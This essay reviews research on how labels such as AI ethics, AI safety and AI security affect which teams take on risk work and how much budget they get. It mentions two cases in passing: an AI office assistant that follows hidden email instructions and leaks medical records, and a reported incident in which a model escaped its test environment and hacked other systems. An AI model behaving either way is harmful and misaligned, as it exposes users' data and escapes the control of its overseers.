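# How the names given to AI risk work affect its uptake in organizations

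## What a name can change and how an effect would be recognized

Companies, governments and universities use several names for their work to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do, chiefly AI ethics, responsible AI, AI safety, alignment and AI security. An employee who wants colleagues to examine a new AI product before its release could propose the same checks to her manager as an ethics review, a safety test or a security test. The name she chooses may affect who the manager passes the proposal to, how much of it the manager funds, or whether the manager ignores it, or it may make no difference.

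Such overlap is common in practice. For *RAI Advocacy*, Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who champion responsible AI ("RAI") at work, nearly all of them in large technology companies. One had pointed out to a product team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails, which protects privacy, was also a responsible AI measure. This gave the decision a second name without changing it.

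A *label* is the name under which a team, programme or field does its risk work, and *uptake* is how far an organization takes that work on. Uptake has three measures: who engages with the work, what budget and staff it gets, and its *scope*, meaning the harms and systems a team must address. These can change independently. A team that changes its name from ethics to security could gain engineers and money but lose its remit to look for discrimination.

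Good figures are scarce. One of the broader sources on budgets is the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), for which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024. Of these, 64% said their organization's budget was insufficient for AI governance (the rules, roles and checks through which an organization controls its AI), and 18% said it was sufficient. These are opinions, but they partly reflect the size of the budget, since 62% of those whose organizations budgeted more than $5 million thought it sufficient.

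### The five names

*AI ethics* is work on moral questions about AI, in practice often on fairness, discrimination, privacy and accountability. *Responsible AI* is the usual corporate name for the policies, reviews and tools a company uses to try to prevent harm from its AI products. For *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?*, Lynch (2022) asked the two heads of a university board on AI ethics about the distinction. Both described ethics as the part of responsible AI concerned with what the right thing to do is, and responsible AI as setting up the structures and roles for developing AI responsibly. The corporate term is broad. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the subject, covers fairness, explainability, privacy, security, accessibility, ethics and safety.

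*AI safety* is work to prevent accidental or large-scale harm from AI, including the loss of human control over it, though some people use the term for every harm that AI can do. *Alignment* is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what people intend. *AI security* is work against deliberate attacks on AI systems and against criminal or hostile use of them. According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), experts agree that security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches, but they disagree about how much safety includes. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security.

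Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to treating alignment as part of safety. She considers making a system do what people want to be an ordinary engineering requirement, whereas safety concerns harm to others, which a system can cause while doing just what its builders intended. In her example, a self-driving car's system requirement is to get into the right lane for a coming turn. Its safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

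Some harms fall under all five names. For example, an AI office assistant might follow hidden instructions in an email and send customers' medical records to a stranger. This would be a breach of privacy (ethics), the kind of product failure that company reviews are meant to catch (responsible AI), harm to the customers (safety), behaviour that the owner never wanted (alignment) and a successful attack (security).

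A team's name could determine whether anyone examines a recruitment model that nobody has tampered with but that ranks women below equally qualified men. This bias clearly falls under ethics and responsible AI, but not under security, since there is no attacker. Lin and colleagues would count it under safety, because they call a medical system with built-in bias unsafe, but a safety team that worries mainly about loss of human control may leave it out. An alignment team might find that the model does what its makers asked.

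### How a name could matter

A name may change what people think the work is. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, a letter that the online school DeepLearning.AI published in February 2025, argues for the term "responsible AI" on the ground that "language shapes thought". Khlaaf argues more specifically that AI developers have been able to avoid asking whom a system's intent might hurt by equating safety with meeting that intent. Careful wording has limits, though. One advocate interviewed by Duran and colleagues built a presentation around what customers cared about, but the executive in the room kept hearing it as an accusation that the technology was racist.

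Names also help decide which department gets the work. In a case study in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, staff at Boston Consulting Group assess each AI project for business, technical, information security, data protection, legal and responsible AI risks, and specialists from several departments then propose safeguards. The heading a risk is filed under probably affects who sees it first. In the report's survey, half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals have taken on AI governance. An association of privacy professionals is likely to hear most from organizations where privacy staff do this work, so these figures may overstate their role.

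It matters which department takes on the work because each has its own tools. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To detect random noise on the line, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it to see whether anything has changed. An eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. A team that mistakes an attack for an accident will use only a checksum. Khlaaf warns of the opposite mistake. In threat modelling, a standard security exercise, engineers work out how outsiders could harm a system, so they can miss the harm the system does to others.

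Employees may read a name as a sign of what their leaders want. In February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", and the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Officials elsewhere whose unit had "safety" in its name could infer that its prospects had worsened before any budget changed. Such signals can also be empty. One advocate interviewed by Duran and colleagues complained of leaders who professed to love responsible AI but left it out of the company's formal objectives.

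Funders and recruits often know little more than the name when they decide whether the work is for them. A founding research director of the British institute recalls, in *Alignment and safety part one*, that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make concern about human extinction respectable by grouping it with problems like self-driving car crashes. The broader name partly succeeded, and others then popularized "AI existential safety" to distinguish the original concern. This is one participant's reading, but a broad name does have the drawback of attracting people who mean something else by it. Lin and colleagues argue from principle that sharper terms would help funding agencies and foundations direct money at particular risks.

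### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Any of these effects would be hard to detect, because organizations seldom change a name and nothing else. A new chief executive might rename the AI ethics team "AI security", move it under the head of information security, double its budget and end its audits for discrimination. If more engineers attend the team's reviews six months later, the name may have drawn them, but so may the money, the team's new boss or the chief executive's interest. Because the changes happened together, comparing the team before and after cannot separate their effects, a problem statisticians call confounding.

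A new name may also be the result of a change in a team's work rather than its cause. For example, a team may drift into security work over two years and only then change its name to match.

Background trends also make a name's effect hard to isolate. Deng and colleagues found that many developers in studies from 2019 to 2022 did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, but that later studies report much wider awareness. Vaast, whose work they review, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. A company that renamed its team in 2022 would probably have seen interest rise under any name. Ethics staff interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) had more control over product decisions than usual during crises, so the effect of a crisis that coincided with a renaming could be mistaken for an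 effect of the name.

Confounding also weakens a finding that seems to show that names affect what senior managers do. In *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions*, Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner collected data from high-ranking executives in 21 defence contractors and found that top executives took part significantly less in issues labelled "crisis" than in issues labelled "opportunity". But crises differ from opportunities in more than name. For example, they usually leave less time, which would keep executives out of the discussion whatever the issue was called.

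### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomized experiment avoids these problems. Researchers randomly assign managers to read a proposal headed either as an ethics review or as a security test, and keep every other word the same. With enough managers, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the heading they saw, so a clear gap in what they approve must come from the heading. The weakness is that the setting is artificial, since someone who spends two minutes on an invented proposal has no budget to defend and no colleagues to face afterwards. Psychologists have run many such framing experiments outside AI, but researchers studying responsible AI in companies have hardly used the method. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments of any kind.

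The next best method is to compare bodies that changed their name with similar bodies that did not. If a renamed team's budget grows by 30% in a year when the budgets of comparable teams grow by 25%, the difference of about five percentage points could be due to the new name, to something else peculiar to that team, or to both.

Investment funds provide an example. *Fund names* (2025), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, covers 1,554 cases between 2016 and 2024 in which a fund added a word about environmental, social or governance matters (ESG) to its name. The analysts gave each fund its own baseline and each quarter its own market-wide shift. They also adjusted for past returns, size and age, and for the carbon intensity and ESG risk rating of the fund's holdings. Renamed funds took in extra money worth 2.2% of their assets in both the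 quarter of the change and the next one, and 8.9% over the first year.

Two findings make the name a more likely cause. *Fund ESG name changes and net flows* (Amzallag, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in flows in the quarters before the change, so the money had not begun to flow early. The gain also depended on the word. Environmental words, among which ESMA counted "ESG" itself, brought in about 16% over the year, while social, governance and sustainability words brought no consistent gain. If renaming alone had drawn the money, any of these words should have worked. The paper groups the result with other findings that a word from a "hot topic" attracts investors.

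ESMA concedes in a footnote that a marketing campaign around the time of the name change could have had an effect. Funds also change what they hold when they change their names. When the EU restricted ESG wording in fund names, IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that 64% of the funds in managers' notices to shareholders changed their name, mostly to drop that wording, and that 56% updated their investment policy to strengthen its sustainability focus. A name probably counts for less inside an organization, because a manager knows far more about a nearby AI team than an investor picking from thousands of funds knows about each one. There are also far fewer renamed AI teams than renamed funds to compare.

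Interviews, unlike a table of budgets, can show how a name works in a particular office. One user-experience researcher told Duran and colleagues that she avoided repeating the word "RAI" to her product team and talked about good design for users instead. Another advocate dropped the usual terms whenever they provoked people into campaigning against the task. Accounts like these make it believable that a name has an effect, but they don't show how large it is. Sixteen of the 22 interviewees worked for one company, all had identified themselves as advocates, and the study includes no accounts from the colleagues they were trying to persuade. The researcher who stopped saying "RAI" had also changed her argument, from principles to users, and either change could have persuaded the team.

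Word counts from papers and documents are the weakest evidence of an effect, though they can cover thousands of texts and date the rise of a term precisely. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, with a language model as a second filter, to select and classify 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, but about half of the researchers in their network had used words from both lists, which suggests that the two communities are not closed. A researcher who cares about discrimination will also choose both the vocabulary of ethics and co-authors with the same interest, so the divide would appear even if the names had no effect.

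## Experiments that change the word and keep the content

A *framing effect* is a change in someone's judgement or choice caused by how another person describes the matter. In *equivalence framing*, psychologists give everyone the same facts in different words, which isolates the effect of the wording. In *emphasis framing*, they stress different aspects of an issue, so people also receive different information. For example, if one manager reads a memo about the lawsuits a chatbot could bring and another reads a memo about harm to teenagers, any difference in their decisions may come from the information rather than the wording.

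The standard example is an experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people unless the authorities acted, and chose between two programmes. Some students read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme. Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same as losing 400, so the change of wording moved the choice by 50 percentage points.

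Even these two versions may not mean the same thing to readers. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), Mandel found that most people take the 200 survivors to mean "at least 200". When he made clear that the numbers were exact, the framing effect disappeared.

A label for AI risk work can change a decision without anybody being irrational, because readers can use it to guess at what the proposal leaves out. A manager who reads a proposal headed "AI security review" could reasonably guess that the team will look out for hackers, even if the text never mentions them. The vaguer the proposal, the more she has to rely on such guesses.

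### Public spending, games and carbon charges

One of the largest known effects of a name comes from American opinion surveys. The General Social Survey, a long-running study of US adults, asked some respondents whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and asked others the same about "assistance to the poor". Rasinski compared the answers from 1984 to 1986 in *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (1989). Between a fifth and a quarter of those asked about welfare said the country spent too little, compared with nearly two-thirds of those asked about assistance to the poor. Smith had already found the same pattern across many surveys in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987). He noted that "welfare" also brought waste and bureaucracy to mind.

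This gap of about 40 points partly reflects a difference in meaning. Welfare is a set of programmes, whereas assistance to the poor is an aim, and someone can support the aim while disliking the programmes. An executive might likewise want AI to be safe but think the company's last "AI safety" team did poor work.

Games give experimenters more control, because they can keep every rule the same and change only the title. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both refuse. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The name of the game*, had Stanford students and Israeli pilots play several rounds. Half of each group heard a name that suggested a competitive market, such as "Wall Street Game", and the other half heard "Community Game". Among the students,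 about two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game. People who knew the players failed to predict who would cooperate, and they expected the name to matter far less than it did.

*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* describes an earlier example from 1974, when researchers got more cooperation by telling players that the game represented "international negotiations" than by telling them it represented "economic bargaining".

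A name like "Community" could work by making people want to cooperate, or by making them expect the other player to. Ellingsen and colleagues tested the two explanations in 2012 with a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". Players again cooperated more under "Community", but the difference disappeared when only one player controlled her own move, and when the players moved in turn, so that the second could see the first's move instead of guessing it. If the name had made players want to cooperate, it should have worked in these versions too. The researchers concluded that the name helps players coordinate by changing what they expect of each other.

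Later experiments make the direction of the effect look less dependable. In *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024) studied groups in which one person contributed first and the others followed. Contributions were lowest when the game was about "Community" and the first contributor was called a "First Mover" rather than a "Leader". An earlier version, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), reported higher contributions under "Wall Street" than under "Community", but the difference disappeared after controlling for players' beliefs about each other. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports that names had mixed effects across a series of similar games, and that players' preferences and beliefs both predicted how much they cooperated.

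Beliefs about what other people will support probably matter inside companies too, because an AI review works only if several departments take part. A head of engineering might lend staff to a "security" programme because she expects the legal and product teams to support anything called "security". If so, the name should influence her less once she can see what the other teams have committed.

A name can also affect only some people. For *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* (2010), Hardisty, Johnson and Weber asked 898 Americans to choose between otherwise identical products, such as airline tickets, one of which cost more because it included a charge for carbon emissions. Some people read that the charge was a carbon tax, others that it was a carbon offset. Republicans and independents were more willing to choose the more expensive product when the charge was called an offset, while the name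 made no difference to Democrats. The researchers traced this to the order of people's thoughts. The word "tax" led those who dislike taxes to think first of reasons against paying. In a company, if the word "safety" put off only the managers of one division, the average result from a survey of all staff might show almost no effect.

### How large the effects are and what weakens them

Framing effects are usually much smaller than in the disease problem. *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998) pooled 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect* (Steiger and Kühberger, 2018) reanalysed the data with a method that allows for journals' preference for positive results, and found an effect of 0.52. An effect of 0.31 would move a person from the middle of a group to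 about the 62nd percentile, and 0.52 to about the 70th. These experiments described risky choices as gains or as losses, so they are only a rough guide to the effect a team's name might have.

The evidence on politics gives less support to the idea that framing changes what people do. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2022) pooled 138 experiments. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour, and its effects were small when people encountered competing frames.

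Competing wordings weaken equivalence framing too. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman gave people problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, but let some of them also read the opposite wording or talk to people who had read it. For those people, the framing effects shrank and often disappeared. Managers routinely hear competing wordings at work, such as when the legal department calls a review "compliance" and the engineers call it "reliability".

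Knowing the subject is a less reliable defence against the effects of wording. McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked patients, doctors and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Among those given the statistics as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those given the same statistics as death rates. The doctors were no less susceptible than the patients. However, their expertise was in medicine, whereas a manager who knows a team well has little left to infer from its name.

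### Names for the technology

Researchers studying AI have mostly varied the name of the technology, not of the work on its risks. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two such experiments before ChatGPT made "AI" an everyday word. In one, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each rated one of ten terms with no further description. On a five-point scale of competence, "artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44. But the term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the system would outperform a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The researchers suspect that the comparison led people to treat every term as "not a human".

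For the other experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version, the system rated Chris's performance from recordings of his calls with customers. In the other, it assigned him a machine part to check. Only the name of the decision-maker varied within each version. Participants gave these average ratings of trust, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Name of the decision-maker | Trust in its rating of Chris | Trust in its choice of task for Chris |
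|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the system rated Chris's work, trust was 1.19 points higher, or nearly one standard deviation, if it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" rather than "artificial intelligence". Some of that gap may be due to the complimentary word "sophisticated". The same term ranked last when the system assigned him a task, so it had no general advantage. What the system did mattered more than its name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning a task than for rating performance, about twice the largest gap between any two names. The names had no significant effect on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure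 was just.

Langer and colleagues suggest that differences in terminology may explain why studies of automated decisions disagree, but their replication only partly supports this. They reused stories from a study by Lee, who had found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. They got the same result with "computer program" and "robot" but not with "algorithm", the word Lee had used. Something other than the name, possibly chance, must therefore explain why the two studies' results for "algorithm" differed.

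"Trustworthy AI" is closer to the vocabulary of risk work, since companies and legislators use it to describe their goals. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI that assists drivers. The two groups gave similar answers about how accountable the AI was for what happened in three stories (3.47 versus 3.53 on a five-point scale), how much they blamed it, and how confident they would feel using it.

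Two of eight questions about accepting the technology did show a difference. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to say that it would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about people's well-being. The result for ease only just reached significance, and with eight independent questions there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will do so by luck. The result for well-being is statistically stronger, but the experiment changed part of the text along with the label. The guidelines for trustworthy AI told readers that such a system should care about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating what they had read, a problem Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge.

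Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, changed the wording of whole articles while keeping the content the same. They took seven to eight pages of published explanations of AI and wrote two versions, one with language that gives AI human characteristics and one without it. The first version included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers asked 718 Americans the same kinds of question before and after reading, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works.

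The analysis used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. This lets researchers find evidence that wording makes little difference, rather than just a lack of evidence that it matters. The articles covered large language models and recommendation systems. Across the two technologies, the data favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

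Another 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, with strong evidence for both changes. The evidence for a change in their views on loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers with their own earlier answers rather than with a control group's, so this result is less reliable than the comparison between the two wordings. It does suggest that a single sitting is long enough to change opinions when the content changes.

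### Messages about the risks

Campaigners who test how to talk about AI risk usually change the whole message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out what would move the public to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

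Respondents had to choose among messages, so these scores measure which messages they preferred, not whether any message changed their minds. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could shift the average. Without one line about an AI therapist, the average for mental health would have been about zero instead of lower. The researchers kept the messages similar in length, but the messages described different harms, such as job loss and extinction. We can learn little from this result about the label "AI safety", since a team with that name could work on either harm.

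Content also persuaded people in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes focus groups whose members reacted continuously to scripts about AI risk. The July script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others. The groups, most of whose members had not heard of the incident, then found the danger much more plausible. However, the story gave them new evidence, so this was very different from changing only a name. The account also doesn't describe random assignment to the two scripts.

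Random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of a word when the word is part of a long message. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of several short messages about AI or to read nothing. Three of the messages appealed to fairness, rights and justice respectively, but all three also complained that companies put profit above the public interest and called for action. A reader who came to support regulation might have been responding to the complaint. The researchers compared each message with no message and treated a significant difference as "evidence that a term influenced a particular outcome", but it is evidence about the effect of the whole message.

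Between February and April 2025, the research organization Rethink Priorities polled US adults on two statements about AI ethics. One expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations. The other added that these problems deserve attention over more speculative harms. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the first statement and 1.0 for the second. A statement that AI poses significant danger scored 1.2, and people who agreed with it also tended to agree with the ethics statements. US adults therefore do not seem to regard ethics and danger from AI as rival causes. The poll does not isolate the effect of a name, though, because it compared full statements and one of the ethics statements made an extra claim.

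### Names for the field

The closest thing to a test of names for AI risk work is another Rethink Priorities study, on terms from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. About 2,100 US adults saw names alone, descriptions alone or both together, and said how much they liked each. Some names shared a description. For instance, people who saw both were shown the same sentence about pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology, randomly labeled either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction". That part of the study isolates the effect of the name, although AI was at most one of the dangers described.

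Names mattered most when people saw them without a description. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" were among the best-liked names on their own, with "global catastrophic risk reduction" just behind, while "existential security" did poorly. Most names became more popular when a description was added, because fewer people gave a neutral answer. The two "giving" names gained nothing from their description and fell behind. They had probably done well on their own because they were easy to understand. "Longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, did badly in every condition, which suggests that people disliked the idea as well as the word.

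In a separate survey, Rethink Priorities asked about 1,200 UK adults to rate several terms, each with its own description. "AI safety" scored 6.00 out of 7, almost the same as "global catastrophic risk reduction" at 5.95 and above "effective giving" at 5.65. Because the descriptions differed, the scores combine the appeal of the name with that of the cause. They also reflect direct comparison, since every respondent rated several items.

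The organization had opened prediction markets on six of the comparisons in its studies to test whether outsiders could foresee the results. Four of the forecasts were wrong, including one that gave a 72% chance that Britons would prefer "effective giving" to "AI safety". Like the people who misjudged the players in the Wall Street Game, the forecasters misjudged how others would react. A company that picks a label by asking a few colleagues what sounds good could easily make the same mistake.

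No published experiment appears to compare how people respond to the same description of AI work when it is labeled "ethics", "safety", "security", "responsible" or "alignment". None of the AI tests set out to recruit managers or budget holders. Many of Langer and colleagues' participants had jobs, but they were judging a system that managed someone else. Rethink Priorities asked people how much they liked a field, not how many of their own engineers they would assign to it.

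## How managers respond to moral, business and legal wording

Management researchers have studied *issue selling*, in which employees try to get managers to commit staff and money to a problem. Few of these studies concern AI. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Dutton and Ashford reasoned that senior managers can attend to only a few of a company's problems at a time, so people further down compete for their attention. An employee selling an issue decides how to package it, including how to describe it and whether to bundle it with other issues. She also decides how to promote it, for instance alone or with allies, and in a private conversation or a formal presentation.

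An engineer who finds that her company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice could present the problem as a patient safety issue. She could also add it to a security review that already has a budget and bring in the head of security as an ally. If she then gets funding, the ally's support may have helped more than the word "security".

Many issues never reach a manager under any name, and studies that compare successful pitches with failed ones leave out the people who decided not to make one. For *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked middle managers what they look for before raising an issue. They most often mentioned top managers willing to listen and a supportive culture, and they took fear of the consequences as a bad sign.

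### Threats and opportunities

Dutton and Jackson (1987), in *Categorizing Strategic Issues*, explained why a label might matter once an issue reaches executives. Executives cannot examine every detail, so they put an issue into a familiar category and assume the details they haven't examined fit it. A "threat" suggests a likely loss and little control, while an "opportunity" suggests a likely gain and a fair amount of control. Dutton and Jackson predicted that executives would involve more people in dealing with an opportunity than with a threat. They expected threats to lead to changes inside the organization, which executives can control more easily than the outside world. According to *Strategic Issues*, a systematic review, researchers have sorted strategic issues into threats and opportunities more often than they have used any other scheme.

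If the prediction holds for AI, a proposal for "AI security" might go to a small group that tightens internal controls, while a proposal for "responsible AI" presented as a way to win customers' trust might also involve the product and sales teams.

Direct evidence is limited. Ashmos and colleagues found that executives took less part in "crises", which fits the prediction, but confounding weakens this evidence. Jackson and Dutton's follow-up, *Discerning Threats and Opportunities* (1988), suggests that the substance of an issue matters a good deal. They identified the features that managers associate with threats and with opportunities, then showed in an experiment that an issue's features lead managers to see it as one or the other. A manager who learns that hackers have stolen customer data through an AI assistant will probably see a threat even if the memo is headed "Building trust".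 A label has more influence when the features are unclear, as they often are for an AI risk that has not yet harmed the company.

### Moral language and the business case

Employees who want their company to do some good are often told to make the business case for it. Some chief executives make the business case in public too. In 2015, Marc Benioff of Salesforce cancelled the company's events in Indiana over a state "religious freedom" law. *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?* (Mayer, 2016) quotes him as saying, "I deliberately sought to make a business case."

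Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) tested the advice in *The money or the morals?* with three surveys of people at work and one experiment. In one survey, they asked 141 working adults to recall a time when they had raised an important social issue with management. Almost half had done so, on issues ranging from local charity to disaster relief and the treatment of women at work. These people then answered questions about how they had made their argument. According to Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, the most successful had used moral language and had also presented the issue as a good fit with the organization's mission and values.

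People may remember their own efforts as more successful than they were, so in another study researchers surveyed 88 pairs, each an employee and the manager that employee had tried to persuade. They recruited the pairs through a business network with members in North America, Asia and Africa. The employees reported how far they had appealed to values, made a business case and tied the issue to the company's mission. The managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and reported whether the organization had taken up the cause. Again, managers gave more attention, time and money when the employee had combined moral language with the mission. Moral language alone was less effective, as was economic language.

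Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which managers at a water utility would join more readily than managers at a paper mill. Mayer suspects that a moral appeal unrelated to the organization's values can backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's work.

In the experiment, by contrast, the business argument did better than the moral one. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine that they supervised staff at a manufacturing company and that an employee had proposed a green technology. The participants read business and moral arguments for the idea and rated how persuasive the employee was. Mayer explains that the participants may have answered as they thought a manager should, by focusing on profit.

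That is plausible, but the surveys also have a weakness, because the employees chose their own wording. A nurse who asks a hospital to extend care to poorer patients is likely to use moral language, mention the hospital's mission and get a sympathetic hearing, but she might have got the same hearing with a business case. Mayer and colleagues describe moral language as "actually most influential", which is more than these results can support. In the surveys, moral appeals tied to a mission were associated with success, but in the experiment, which had more control over the wording, financial appeals did better.

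The differences were also modest. In an earlier account of the research, Mayer's 2016 chart shows the effectiveness of moral language with and without a fit to the mission, on an axis that runs only from 5 to 6. The same account reports that making the business case had no effect across five studies, so employees who always rely on it may be overrating it.

Mayer and colleagues also looked at why moral language might work. Their data suggested that managers gave their support because they expected to feel guilty if they refused. They did not find evidence that moral language inspires managers to do good. Using the word "ethics" in a product meeting could therefore be risky, since a manager may hear it as an accusation, as one executive did in the interviews by Duran and colleagues.

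The best argument may also depend on the audience. In three further studies, Mayer looked at how managers' hiring plans varied with the reason their company gave for valuing diversity. The business case worked better with white men, while the moral case worked better with women and managers from racial minorities. Advice to make the business case could therefore be sound in a company where white men control most of the budgets, even if it isn't sound in general.

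The speaker's moral reputation also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* describes Van Zant and Moore's tests of the justifications that leaders give their staff. In one scenario, participants supported a chief executive's programme as long as they thought he or she was a moral person, whether the justification was moral or practical. Moral justifications also softened the backlash if a decision turned out badly. A company with a poor record on AI may therefore gain little by calling its new team "AI ethics".

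For AI risk work, the research suggests choosing a name that matches what the company already says about itself. "AI safety" would suit a carmaker or an airline, where safety is part of the mission, better than an advertising firm. The comparison with disaster relief is limited because a gift costs money but does not imply that the company has done anything wrong. An AI review looks for faults in the company's own product and may delay its release, so managers have a stronger reason to resist it, whatever its name.

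### Why employees avoid moral words

Managers tend to avoid talking about business in moral terms, even when they act for moral reasons. *The Moral Muteness of Managers* (Bird and Waters, 1989) calls this "moral muteness" and reports that many business people see moral talk as a threat to harmony at work, to their effectiveness and to their image as people with power. Rice Business describes a similar finding by Sonenshein, that employees who try to influence their superiors sell social causes by framing them in "work-friendly terms".

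This reluctance makes the surveys by Mayer and colleagues harder to interpret. The employees who spoke in moral terms may have been those who already knew their manager would listen. Someone with a hostile manager would more likely have talked about costs or kept quiet. In that case, the manager's attitude would explain both the moral language and its success.

Specialists have less freedom to keep quiet about such issues, since raising them is their job. In *Pitching for social change*, Wickert and de Bakker studied corporate social responsibility managers who have to win over colleagues with little feeling for the moral side of an issue. An AI ethics lead who needs engineers from a team with a deadline is in much the same position.

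A neutral name such as "quality" lets an employee raise a problem without accusing anyone. But Bird and Waters argued that silence about morality does harm that builds up over years, as managers forget that their decisions have a moral side, abuses go unaddressed and ethical standards lose authority. A bias test that engineers know only as a "quality check" might be easy to introduce, but it might also be easily cut later because nobody remembers whom it protects.

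### From affirmative action to diversity management

American companies have already renamed one large programme of work on harm, their efforts against discrimination, and historians can trace the change over decades. In 1961, President Kennedy ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by employers generally. Neither the order nor the Act spelled out what a company had to do. *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (Dobbin, 2009) shows that personnel managers worked this out, largely by using practices they had favoured since the 1950s, such as advertising every vacancy and evaluating performance in writing.

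At first, personnel managers promoted these practices in legal language, as protection against lawsuits. The argument was strong in the 1970s, when civil rights suits rose from several hundred a year to more than 5,000 by the end of the decade, and AT&T agreed to settlements worth $75 million in 1973 and 1974. Company lawyers were less willing to promote such protection because no court had approved the remedies. The personnel profession grew tenfold by the end of the century, while the workforce only doubled.

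How the work was done depended on which profession won it. Dobbin suggests that lawyers might have written more employee rights into company rules, and that accountants might have set up systems to look for unequal pay. Personnel managers used their own tools, and a security or privacy department in charge of AI risk would probably use its own too.

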